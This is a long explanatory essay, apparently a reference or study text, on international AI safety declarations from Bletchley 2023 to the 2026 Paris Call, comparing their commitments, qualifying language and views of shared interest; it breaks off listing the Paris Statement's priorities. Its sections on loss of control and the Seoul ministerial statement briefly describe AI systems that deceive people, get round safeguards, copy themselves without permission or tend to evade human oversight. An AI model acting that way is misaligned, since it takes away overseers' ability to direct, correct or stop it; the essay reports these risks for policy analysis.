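# What international declarations on AI safety promise, and how they define shared interests

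## What an AI declaration is and how to read one

Since November 2023, governments have issued a series of joint texts on artificial intelligence (AI), most of them at international summits. The texts describe the technology's possible benefits and harms and state how the governments intend to respond. The series began at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced their own texts, and two more, about keeping the most advanced systems under control, followed in autumn 2026. Almost all of the texts appeal to a shared interest, meaning something that the signatories, or all people, stand to gain or lose together, but they differ considerably on what that interest is.

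An AI declaration is a public document in which governments, sometimes alongside companies, state views and intentions without taking on legal duties. Declarations are soft law, meaning written norms that states accept publicly but no court can enforce. A signatory may be a government, an international organisation or a company, and it may have signed, endorsed or joined the declaration.

### Treaties and declarations

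The nearest binding counterpart is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

A government first signs a treaty to announce that it means to join. It accepts the treaty's duties only when it ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. The treaty takes effect once enough signatories have ratified it. This convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

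The treaty is still some way from entering into force. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, and a Council of Europe leaflet (2026) counts every member of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, among the 21. By mid-2026 only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Until the treaty enters into force, its signatories have only the general duty not to defeat its purpose while they decide whether to ratify.

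Canada and Japan signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on 11 February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. At a summit in Paris that week, both also signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement). Unlike the Paris Statement, the convention requires further steps after signature, and neither government had taken the next one by mid-2026.

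The EU moved much faster on the Paris Statement than on the convention. On 4 February 2025 the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) put the statement to the member governments for approval as a non-binding instrument. Written voting opened the next day and, after two extensions, closed on 6 February with all delegations in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). The EU took twenty months to go from signing the convention to ratifying it. That process required the consent of the European Parliament, which approved it by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

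Treaties also leave formal records that declarations lack. When Ukraine signed the convention in May 2025, it filed a formal notice, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, saying it would take "other appropriate measures" to deal with private companies. The phrase is about as vague as anything in a summit text, but Ukraine had to choose it openly, under a numbered article, and the database has a field for other states' objections.

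### Why governments sign what no court enforces

Declarations are attractive partly because they are quick to agree and open to companies, which cannot become parties to a treaty. In November 2026, nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and nine governments put their names to the text that the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and that its French hosts call the Paris Call. Rivals will also join a declaration that imposes few legal obligations on them. The United States and China, for example, both support the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations.

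The UK government (2023) made a modest claim for the Bletchley Declaration when announcing it, presenting it as a shared understanding of AI's opportunities and risks and of the need for governments to work together. In their account to the UK Parliament, ministers listed the declaration beside more tangible results of the summit effort: a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. On this view, a declaration gives political backing to the work by officials and scientists that follows. It also gives later negotiators a text to start from. The leaders at Seoul built explicitly on Bletchley, and the signatories of the Paris Call named both the Seoul company commitments and the previous September's call for control as groundwork.

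Some evidence suggests that governments take their signatures seriously. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris Statement, and the British government publicly explained why, as HCAMag reported in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. A government that thought the text meant nothing could have signed it anyway. But this shows only that signing has political consequences. A government may not want to be seen endorsing a text even if it doesn't expect anyone to hold it to the wording.

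The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised this gap, complaining that the Paris Call "lacks teeth", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. It is true that no court can enforce the Call, or any other declaration in the series. Signatories may still keep their word, but only their conduct can show whether they do.

### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

The governments at Bletchley used "frontier" AI to mean highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing data. The term also included narrow systems, which do a single job, if their capabilities could cause harm.

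The word "today's" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it sets the threshold at the level of November 2023, which many unremarkable models have since passed. The more sensible reading is that the threshold rises with the field, so that "frontier AI" always means the most capable models of the moment. Neither of the texts from autumn 2026 defines the term, so a company could argue that its model falls outside it.

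Misuse, the simpler of the two dangers that the texts connect with such models, occurs when someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The ministers who met in Seoul gave the example of a model that helps non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. At Bletchley, the governments wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the fit between what a system pursues and what people want from it. The Seoul ministers were more concrete, describing systems that get round safeguards, deceive people, or copy themselves and adapt without human permission. By November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call were using the words "loss of control".

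A government might promise to restrict access to AI systems and prosecute people who misuse them. Neither measure helps much if the problem is the system's own behaviour. The usual proposals for that are testing before release, monitoring, and a reliable way to switch the system off.

### The ladder of verbs

Once it is clear what a sentence is about, the next thing to look for is its operative verb, the one that shows how far a signatory binds itself. From weakest to strongest, the common ones are these:

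- *Note.* In the New Delhi text, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade carries as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the participants "take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI". They acknowledge that the document exists. They do not promise to use it.
- *Recognise.* "We recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks," wrote the ministers at Seoul, whose texts the Australian government collected under the title *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They accept that something is true, here that a job is theirs, without a date or a plan for doing it.
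- *Encourage.* At Bletchley the governments "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability". The effort falls on somebody else, mainly the developers.
- *Intend.* "We intend to coordinate our efforts," runs the Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the leaders' declaration. Here the signatories describe their own future conduct, but people may change their intentions.
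- *Resolve.* "We resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" is from Bletchley. It reports a decision already taken.
- *Commit.* In the Paris Call the signatories "commit today to establishing a structured framework for cooperation". This is a promise, and a signatory can break it.

The ladder is a reading aid. No rule sets its order, and a diplomat could reasonably swap two neighbouring verbs in the middle. The verb's object matters too, because a strong verb can introduce a vague promise. The New Delhi participants "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", and it is hard to imagine what would breach that commitment. The governments at Bletchley used a weaker verb when they resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but anyone can check whether such a network exists and who pays for it.

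"Call for" falls outside the ladder because, grammatically, it makes a request without promising anything. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders call for companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, for governments to coordinate standards, and for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution". Most of these leaders lead or represent governments that belong to the UN, so they are partly asking themselves to act.

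### What "as appropriate" does

Qualifiers can greatly weaken a commitment. The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. In one case, the governments resolve to cooperate in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The qualifier applies only to acting, and each government judges for itself when action is appropriate, so a government that does nothing can always say that action was not yet appropriate.

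Even the promises that look firmest are qualified in the same way. Under the Paris Call, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, which is fairly plain. They also commit to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could satisfy that last clause by carrying on as before. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms uses the same verb, "commit", but it is stronger because its only limit is that the operations be "within their control", and it also covers training and internal use.

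Other phrases also soften the commitments. The Seoul Statement of Intent introduces its list of joint steps with "may include". The Bletchley Declaration allows that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

Parties can add such qualifiers in good faith. Legal systems differ, ministers cannot promise what only a parliament can enact, and publishing everything a test reveals about a dangerous capability could do harm. A fair way to judge a qualifier is by who decides when it applies, which in these texts is nearly always the party making the promise.

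### The main texts, 2023–2026

| Date | Text | Host or convener | Signatories | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in Oct 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | South Korea, with the UK | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | South Korea, with the UK | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
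| 10–11 Feb 2025 | Paris Statement | France, with India | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| 18–19 Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | India | 91 countries and organisations by 24 Feb | Yes | Yes |
| 21 Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris Call | France | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | No |
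| Nov 2026 | US-led accord on AI technology and supply networks | United States | 9 governments | Yes | No |

The last row is based on a press report, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

Sources disagree about several of these totals, mostly for mundane reasons. For example, the official Bletchley page lists "countries represented", which strictly means those that attended, but the British government announced that all of them had agreed to the declaration.

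The list of Paris Statement signatories from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 names, 58 of them countries. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gives 58 countries, while HCAMag counts 64 signatories, perhaps because some joined late.

The number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration rose within days. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 on 21 February. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 91. The Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 89, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so its copy probably dates from between the two reports.

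Sources differ on how many countries endorsed the Call for Control. At its launch, the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. The next day, both Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and The Hague Insider, in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), reported 21 countries. The original list names leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The higher count could reflect a new endorsement, since the text stayed open to other leaders, or it could come from counting Finland twice.

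Titles can also be confusing. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls the November 2026 text the "Paris Call", the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls it a "joint declaration", and the Dutch government's site calls it the "Paris Declaration". The 2026 text is a different document from the Paris Statement of 2025.

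### Five views of the shared interest

The texts also differ in framing, meaning what they treat as the problem, who is affected, who is responsible and what would count as success. Together with the diplomacy around them, they reflect five views of the shared interest. At Bletchley and Seoul, it was chiefly an interest in managing a common danger that no country could manage alone. In the Paris Statement and at New Delhi, it was an interest in sharing benefits, and the worry was that some countries would miss out. The autumn 2026 calls put human control first, on the view that people everywhere lose if nobody can stop an AI system. The US-led accord of November 2026 reflects a fourth view, that national interests come before common ones and that states should cooperate with partners against the risks that rivals pose. The fifth view, found mainly in the United Nations, Chinese diplomacy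 and BRICS (the grouping named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), starts from the equal standing of all states and holds that no group of countries may define the common interest for the rest. A government can hold several of these views at once, or at least sign texts that reflect them. Canada is the only government whose name is on all of the first seven texts in the table.

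## The view that states share a danger: Bletchley 2023 and Seoul 2024

The view that states share a danger none of them can manage alone developed at two summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process (2023) was a forerunner. Two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders welcomed its guiding principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They called on developers to adopt the code and wrote of protecting "the rule of law and democratic values".

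The British hosts wanted a summit with a narrower topic and a wider guest list than existing forums. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports their view that those forums either dealt mainly with other questions or brought together advanced economies. Frank checked the membership of the G7, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) and the Global Partnership on AI, and found that nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of them.

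### The Bletchley Declaration from start to finish

The Bletchley Declaration begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and warns of its dangers later. The governments affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible "for the good of all". They then list areas where people already encounter AI, such as housing, employment, health and justice, and uses they hope for in areas such as food security and clean energy. They connect all this with human rights and with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on poverty, health and the environment.

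Everyday harms come next, before any discussion of the frontier. The governments acknowledge "significant risks, including in those domains of daily life" and list what needs attention, including fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human oversight. They also mention manipulated and deceptive content, and say all of these issues are "critically important" and urgent to address. In the version the UK government published, these matters fill the first three paragraphs.

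In the fourth paragraph, the governments identify "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. Their definition of frontier AI covers some narrow systems as well as general-purpose models, so a program that only designs proteins could qualify. Biotechnology and cybersecurity are among the domains that especially concern the governments. They set no threshold for computing power or test scores, so each government has to judge which systems count as frontier AI.

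The Bletchley Declaration says part of the problem is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. Its strongest sentence says there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the models' "most significant capabilities".

The sentence describes harm as possible, without estimating its likelihood, giving a date or specifying who would suffer. Governments could agree to it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or one in a million. That makes it weaker than it sounds, but it still matters that the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia all accepted the word "catastrophic". They also accepted that the harm might be unintentional, so none of them can later say it agreed only that deliberate misuse was a danger.

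The passage does not present any signatory as a threat to another. CSIS's Frank noticed the same omission in the summit's discussion of cybersecurity, which seemed to him to deal only with non-state groups, although many specialists in Washington regard China as a major concern. He thought the hosts had gone to such trouble to invite China that they could hardly let the meeting turn into an argument between rivals. States could agree that they shared a danger largely because it was said to come from criminals, terrorists or the machine itself, all of which every government can oppose.

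The governments argue for cooperation in a single sentence, which says that many "risks arising from AI are inherently international in nature" and that cooperation is therefore the best way to deal with them. They do not explain which risks are international or why. They resolve to work together but leave room for national differences. Countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and they may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Two signatories that share the concern could therefore put the same model in different risk categories.

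The governments want companies, universities and civil society (charities, unions and campaign groups) to take part, and they welcome policies that help developing countries build up their own AI capacity. They assign "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of frontier systems, but they require nothing of them. They only "encourage" these developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

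Near the end of the Bletchley Declaration, the governments set a two-part agenda. The first part is to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", which means that each government will make its own policies and collaborate with the others "as appropriate".

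"Shared concern" is also a fairly easy standard to meet. A risk gets onto the agenda because enough governments worry about it, and the text includes no method for ranking risks. At the summit itself, delegates "expressed a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

To serve the agenda, the governments resolve to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", intended to supply the best available science for policy and the public good. The network is to include and complement existing collaborations, so it need not be a new body, and the text provides no money or staff for it. The governments finally promise to maintain an inclusive global dialogue and to meet again in 2024, the only deadline in the document.

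### A smaller group and a list of harder ideas

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of leaders, from ten countries and the EU, met executives from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. They agreed on a plan for testing new models, which the UK government set out in *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. The tests were to cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. The governments planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely.

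Under the plan, governments would work, as appropriate, with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which narrows the idea of a shared interest. On the first day, 28 countries had agreed that the danger concerned everyone. The second day's group, which would organise the testing, was much smaller and had no member from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The same ten countries and the EU would sign the leaders' declaration at Seoul.

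The delegates also discussed several ideas that appear nowhere in the declaration. The UK government's summary, which Britain wrote as chair and which binds nobody else, lists them as more ambitious policies for later meetings:

- Several participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law or regulation.
- Someone suggested presuming models dangerous until their developers prove them safe, with "gates" that a model must pass before release.
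- Another proposal would have governments test models early in training, long before a company has a product to sell.
- Critical infrastructure, in one suggestion, should have "an infallible off-switch".

The summary also uses the phrase "loss of control", which the governments avoided in the declaration, choosing the milder "issues of control". The difference suggests that participants were more willing to discuss the more frightening version of the problem than their governments were to include it in a signed declaration.

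### Three government texts from Seoul

Governments produced three documents in Seoul, though people often speak of "the Seoul Declaration" as if it were the only one. Leaders agreed on a declaration and an annex, and a larger group of ministers issued a separate statement the next day. The Australian government published all three together.

The leaders' Seoul Declaration has the highest rank. According to The Asia Business Daily, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said it raised Bletchley's ministerial-level agreement to the level of heads of state. Ten countries and the EU joined it, down from 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley.

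It is also the broadest of the three in subject and the least alarming. The leaders treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Innovation covers the growth of AI industries, and inclusivity covers sharing benefits and narrowing gaps "between and within countries". The leaders write of "opportunities and challenges" and "the broad range of risks", but they no longer mention catastrophe, weapons or control, even though the declaration's signatories had warned of catastrophic harm six months earlier.

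The leaders also want AI "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The Bletchley text mentions human rights but not democratic values or the rule of law. Both phrases match the G7 statement of the previous autumn, and the Seoul leaders also endorsed the G7's code of conduct. The wording changes which states the text's "we" can include. A one-party state can fear a rogue AI system as much as any other state, but it can't easily join a pledge to promote democratic values. China took part in the summit but signed none of the three texts. The leaders recognised that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI", and they offered the other states inclusion in "conversations around AI governance".

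The annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, is more technical. The same leaders want reliable, reproducible evidence about AI safety and testing methods that are compatible across borders. They list possible steps, such as exchanging or jointly building tests, sharing information about models' limitations and monitoring accidents. They also endorse the new AI safety institutes and say they aim to form a network "among key partners". At Bletchley, the governments had called for an "internationally inclusive" research network. The two phrases may refer to different networks, but "among key partners" leaves far more room to choose the members.

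The statement is about the safety of "commercially and publicly available AI systems". That phrase excludes a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is. The next day, the ministers used nearly the same words to describe their own role in managing the risks of frontier models.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement has the wider membership, with 27 countries and the EU, and describes the danger most specifically. Its signatories are mostly the same as Bletchley's, with Mexico and New Zealand added and Brazil, China and Ireland missing. The ministers describe two ways a model could pose a "severe" risk.

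One, mentioned earlier, is that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. The word "meaningfully" excludes a model that only repeats information anyone could find in a library book. The words "non-state actors" exclude governments, although the ministers affirm the importance of the treaties that ban such weapons.

The other is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance through the deception and self-copying already described. Bletchley lacked the idea of propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it could do. A model that could deceive its testers but never does is a different problem from one that does so regularly, and developers need different tests to find out which they have. The ministers admit that they need more evidence about risks from highly "agentic" models, meaning those that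 carry out long tasks on their own.

They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone took steps to reduce them, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. This plan came closer than any earlier text in the series to specifying when a model becomes dangerous. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

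The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published the same day, described this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". The statement itself is more cautious. The ministers "plan to collaborate" to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". They do not call the thresholds shared or say what anyone would do if a model crossed one.

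Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers also choose cautious verbs for safety. They write "we are committed" four times, always about innovation or inclusivity: easier access to AI resources for small firms, more resources for researchers, AI education, and technology for problems such as climate change. In the section on safety they recognise, acknowledge, encourage, affirm and plan. Governments may have made firmer promises in areas such as education and small business because they have long experience of funding them.

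*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge common views or pursue common goals separately. Collaboration means doing something jointly, as when the American and British safety institutes ran a testing exercise together. The ministers were coordinating when they signed the Ministerial Statement, though the statement also announces some future collaboration.

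### What the companies promised

Companies made the firmest promise at Seoul. On the first day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text separate from the three government documents. The developers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic; Mistral AI of France; Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea; G42 of the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

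Sixteen companies made these public commitments at the summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of Britain's approach to AI regulation, the commitments drew on safety frameworks that three of the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already adopted.

The full text, reproduced as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks each company to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The core of the procedure has four steps:

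1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models before it deploys them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless it reduced them enough. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples.
3. It explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by guarding its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
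4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may develop or deploy the model further only if it judges that the remaining risks would stay below the line.

The fourth step ends with the companies' strongest promise. "In the extreme," they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no available measure can keep its risks below the thresholds. This is the only place in the eight numbered paragraphs where "commit" is the main verb. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul did not promise anything comparable, such as a ban on models that failed a test.

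In the UK government's announcement, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release their models, and that countries would work together to determine where risks become severe. She did not mention that the companies also promised not to develop models beyond those thresholds. That promise is harder to interpret, because a company often learns what a model can do only after training it. The most workable reading is that a developer stops work on a model once it finds a risk above the threshold and cannot reduce it.

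The company does nearly all the judging. It chooses the thresholds, measures its models against them and decides whether its precautions are good enough. Two provisions make this less circular. It should be "possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and the company has to explain publicly how it is carrying out the commitments. But it may withhold information whose release would increase risk, and commercial secrets when the harm of revealing them outweighs the benefit to society. It must also explain "how, if at all" outside parties such as governments and academics take part in its assessments, so it can comply without involving any outsiders.

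The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. This is sensible in a young field, but a company could also raise a threshold that one of its models was about to cross, as long as it did so publicly.

The companies defined frontier AI to cover less than the governments had at Bletchley. They kept highly capable general-purpose models but left out narrow systems. The commitments therefore do not cover a specialised tool for designing proteins, which could count as frontier AI under the declaration.

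### Why rivals might want the same science

University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the policy analyst Trisha Ray, records how the two largest AI powers argued for cooperation at Bletchley. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said nations could compete vigorously and still "search for global solutions to global problems". Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for collaboration on the unintended harms of frontier models. According to the UK government's announcement of the company commitments, the South Korean minister Lee Jong-Ho said at Seoul that safety was beyond "a single country or company alone".

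Their premise is that borders do little to contain the danger. If a model in one country helps someone make a pathogen, the disease can spread to every other country. A system that copies itself across the internet can cross borders too. A government with strict rules is therefore still at risk from carelessness in countries without them, and it can't remove that risk by being more careful itself.

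The argument that rivals who share a danger should do research together needs a further step about information, which a small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that a government values being first with a new model at 10, that it must skip safety tests to get there first, and that it would count an accident as a loss of 100. If its officials think that skipping the tests adds a 2 per cent chance of an accident, the expected loss is 2, and skipping them looks worthwhile. If they learn that the figure is really 20 per cent, the expected loss is 20, and testing is the better choice, even if the rival keeps racing and the government feels no more goodwill or trust towards it than before.

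Now suppose that the rival would also lose 100 in the accident. The rival then has a selfish reason to make sure the first government sees the evidence. But a warning from a competitor sounds like a trick to slow the other side down. A scientific assessment that experts from both countries helped write is harder to dismiss. This is the best argument for the first half of the Bletchley agenda, and it explains why the governments could share an understanding while keeping their policies separate. It also explains the decision to commission a joint scientific report. In its 2026 edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a British minister was still calling for "an up-to-date, shared understanding" of what AI can do.

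Joint research could also give both governments a reason to go faster, if it showed that the risk was 2 per cent. Someone who favours shared science but won't accept that possibility has decided the answer in advance.

Rivals have helped each other in this way before. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war, so the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. The early devices were also simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing how the weapons themselves worked.

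Much AI safety work is harder to separate from the technology it is meant to make safe. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also make models more useful, so a country could strengthen a rival by sharing them. Tests of whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge may themselves contain such knowledge. Jointly developed software gives a hostile partner a chance to hide a backdoor (a concealed means of access). Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the most suitable subjects for cooperation may be common protocols and ways of verifying what others are doing with AI. These cover much less than the whole of AI safety science, which makes some of the qualifiers in the summit texts look reasonable. The Seoul leaders, for example, wanted to share information about models' risks only "as appropriate".

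The narrow focus also has a practical defence. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) compare the summits with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They think the treaty succeeded partly because its scope was clear. They argue that no other forum was devoted to the most capable AI systems, and that regular meetings helped turn talk into promises. At Seoul, for instance, governments got companies to agree to present their safety frameworks at the following summit. Velasco and colleagues concede, however, that a meeting only about danger may seem to neglect AI's potential benefits.

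### Whose dangers came first

The main objection to the summit came from more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the American and British trade union federations, who published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 30 October 2023, before it began. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes their description of a "closed door event" preoccupied with "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They added that the companies that built those systems now wanted to shape the rules. They were concerned about harms that were already happening: algorithms that fire people, lenders that judge applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predicting crime.

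The American vice-president made a gentler version of the argument two days later, on the summit's opening day. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action. She then asked, of an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" She said a definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She made this criticism as the representative of a government that agreed to the declaration the same day.

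Hall and Ray offered a less comfortable explanation for the summit's success. They suggested that "nebulous long-term risks" may bring governments together more easily than disputes over disinformation or copyright. Governments can agree that a future catastrophe would be bad without giving anything up today. If Hall and Ray are right, the broad support at Bletchley is weak evidence of a shared interest, because the governments may only have found a subject on which it was easy to agree.

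The texts offer a good reply, at least to the charge that the governments forgot present harms. The Bletchley Declaration discusses those harms before it turns to frontier AI, and the governments called them urgent. According to the UK government's summary, delegates wanted to tackle them with the same energy as frontier risks. At Seoul, the leaders and ministers gave inclusivity the same prominence as safety.

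The governments at Bletchley mention everyday harms, but mostly "welcome" efforts under way elsewhere to address them. The agenda, the research network and the renewed cooperation are all for frontier safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, presents this as a sensible division of labour, since the UN, the OECD, the G20 and other bodies were already working on the wider questions.

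The division makes the most sense when a country can fix a problem by itself. If a British lender marks people down for their postcode, Parliament can change the law without consulting anyone, but no parliament can deal alone with a dangerous model that a company trains abroad. The Bletchley governments said they were cooperating because many AI risks are "inherently international", and that reason would justify giving priority to dangerous models trained abroad.

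The same reason applies to some other problems that were left off the agenda. Before the summit, a post on the LSE's blog described workers in Kenya who labelled data for AI systems, some of it distressing, for less than two dollars an hour, and communities in South America living beside lithium mines that use a lot of water. These harms were already real in 2023, and they are international because the workers and their customers are in different countries. The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither the workers nor the mining communities. The Seoul ministers did encourage developers to consider their energy and resource use, but they did not mention the people who label the data.

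The other half of the objection, that a few rich states came before the rest, also fits some texts better than others. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and all but Brazil signed the Ministerial Statement. Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa. Yet Hall and Ray found that the Global South (roughly, the world's poorer countries) had little representation outside government delegations. Some participants learned they were going a month or less beforehand, and British visas took three weeks on average.

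Critics were still making this complaint in 2026. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes the early summits as led by the Global North and narrow in their safety strategies. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, argue that solidarity and AI's effects on society were never truly central to any of the summits, including the later ones in Paris and New Delhi. If so, the focus on frontier risk can't fully explain the neglect, because it continued after the hosts chose other themes.

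The Chinese delegation at Bletchley also asked for developing countries to have a larger part in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Wu told the delegates that large and small countries had "equal rights" to build and use AI, Reuters reported. China agreed to the declaration that day, although the text contains no such right.

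## The view that states share a benefit: Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

France hosted the third AI summit in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth a year later. Both governments wanted the agenda to cover more than the dangers of frontier AI, and the texts from their summits treat AI's benefits as the interest that states share.

### What the Paris Statement contains

The Paris Statement covers civil uses of AI only, according to a note above the text in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In the full version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the participants describe their aim as advancing the public interest and bridging "digital divides", the gaps between people who can use digital technology and people who can't. They set six priorities:

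- making AI more accessible, to reduce those divides
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that are good for work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

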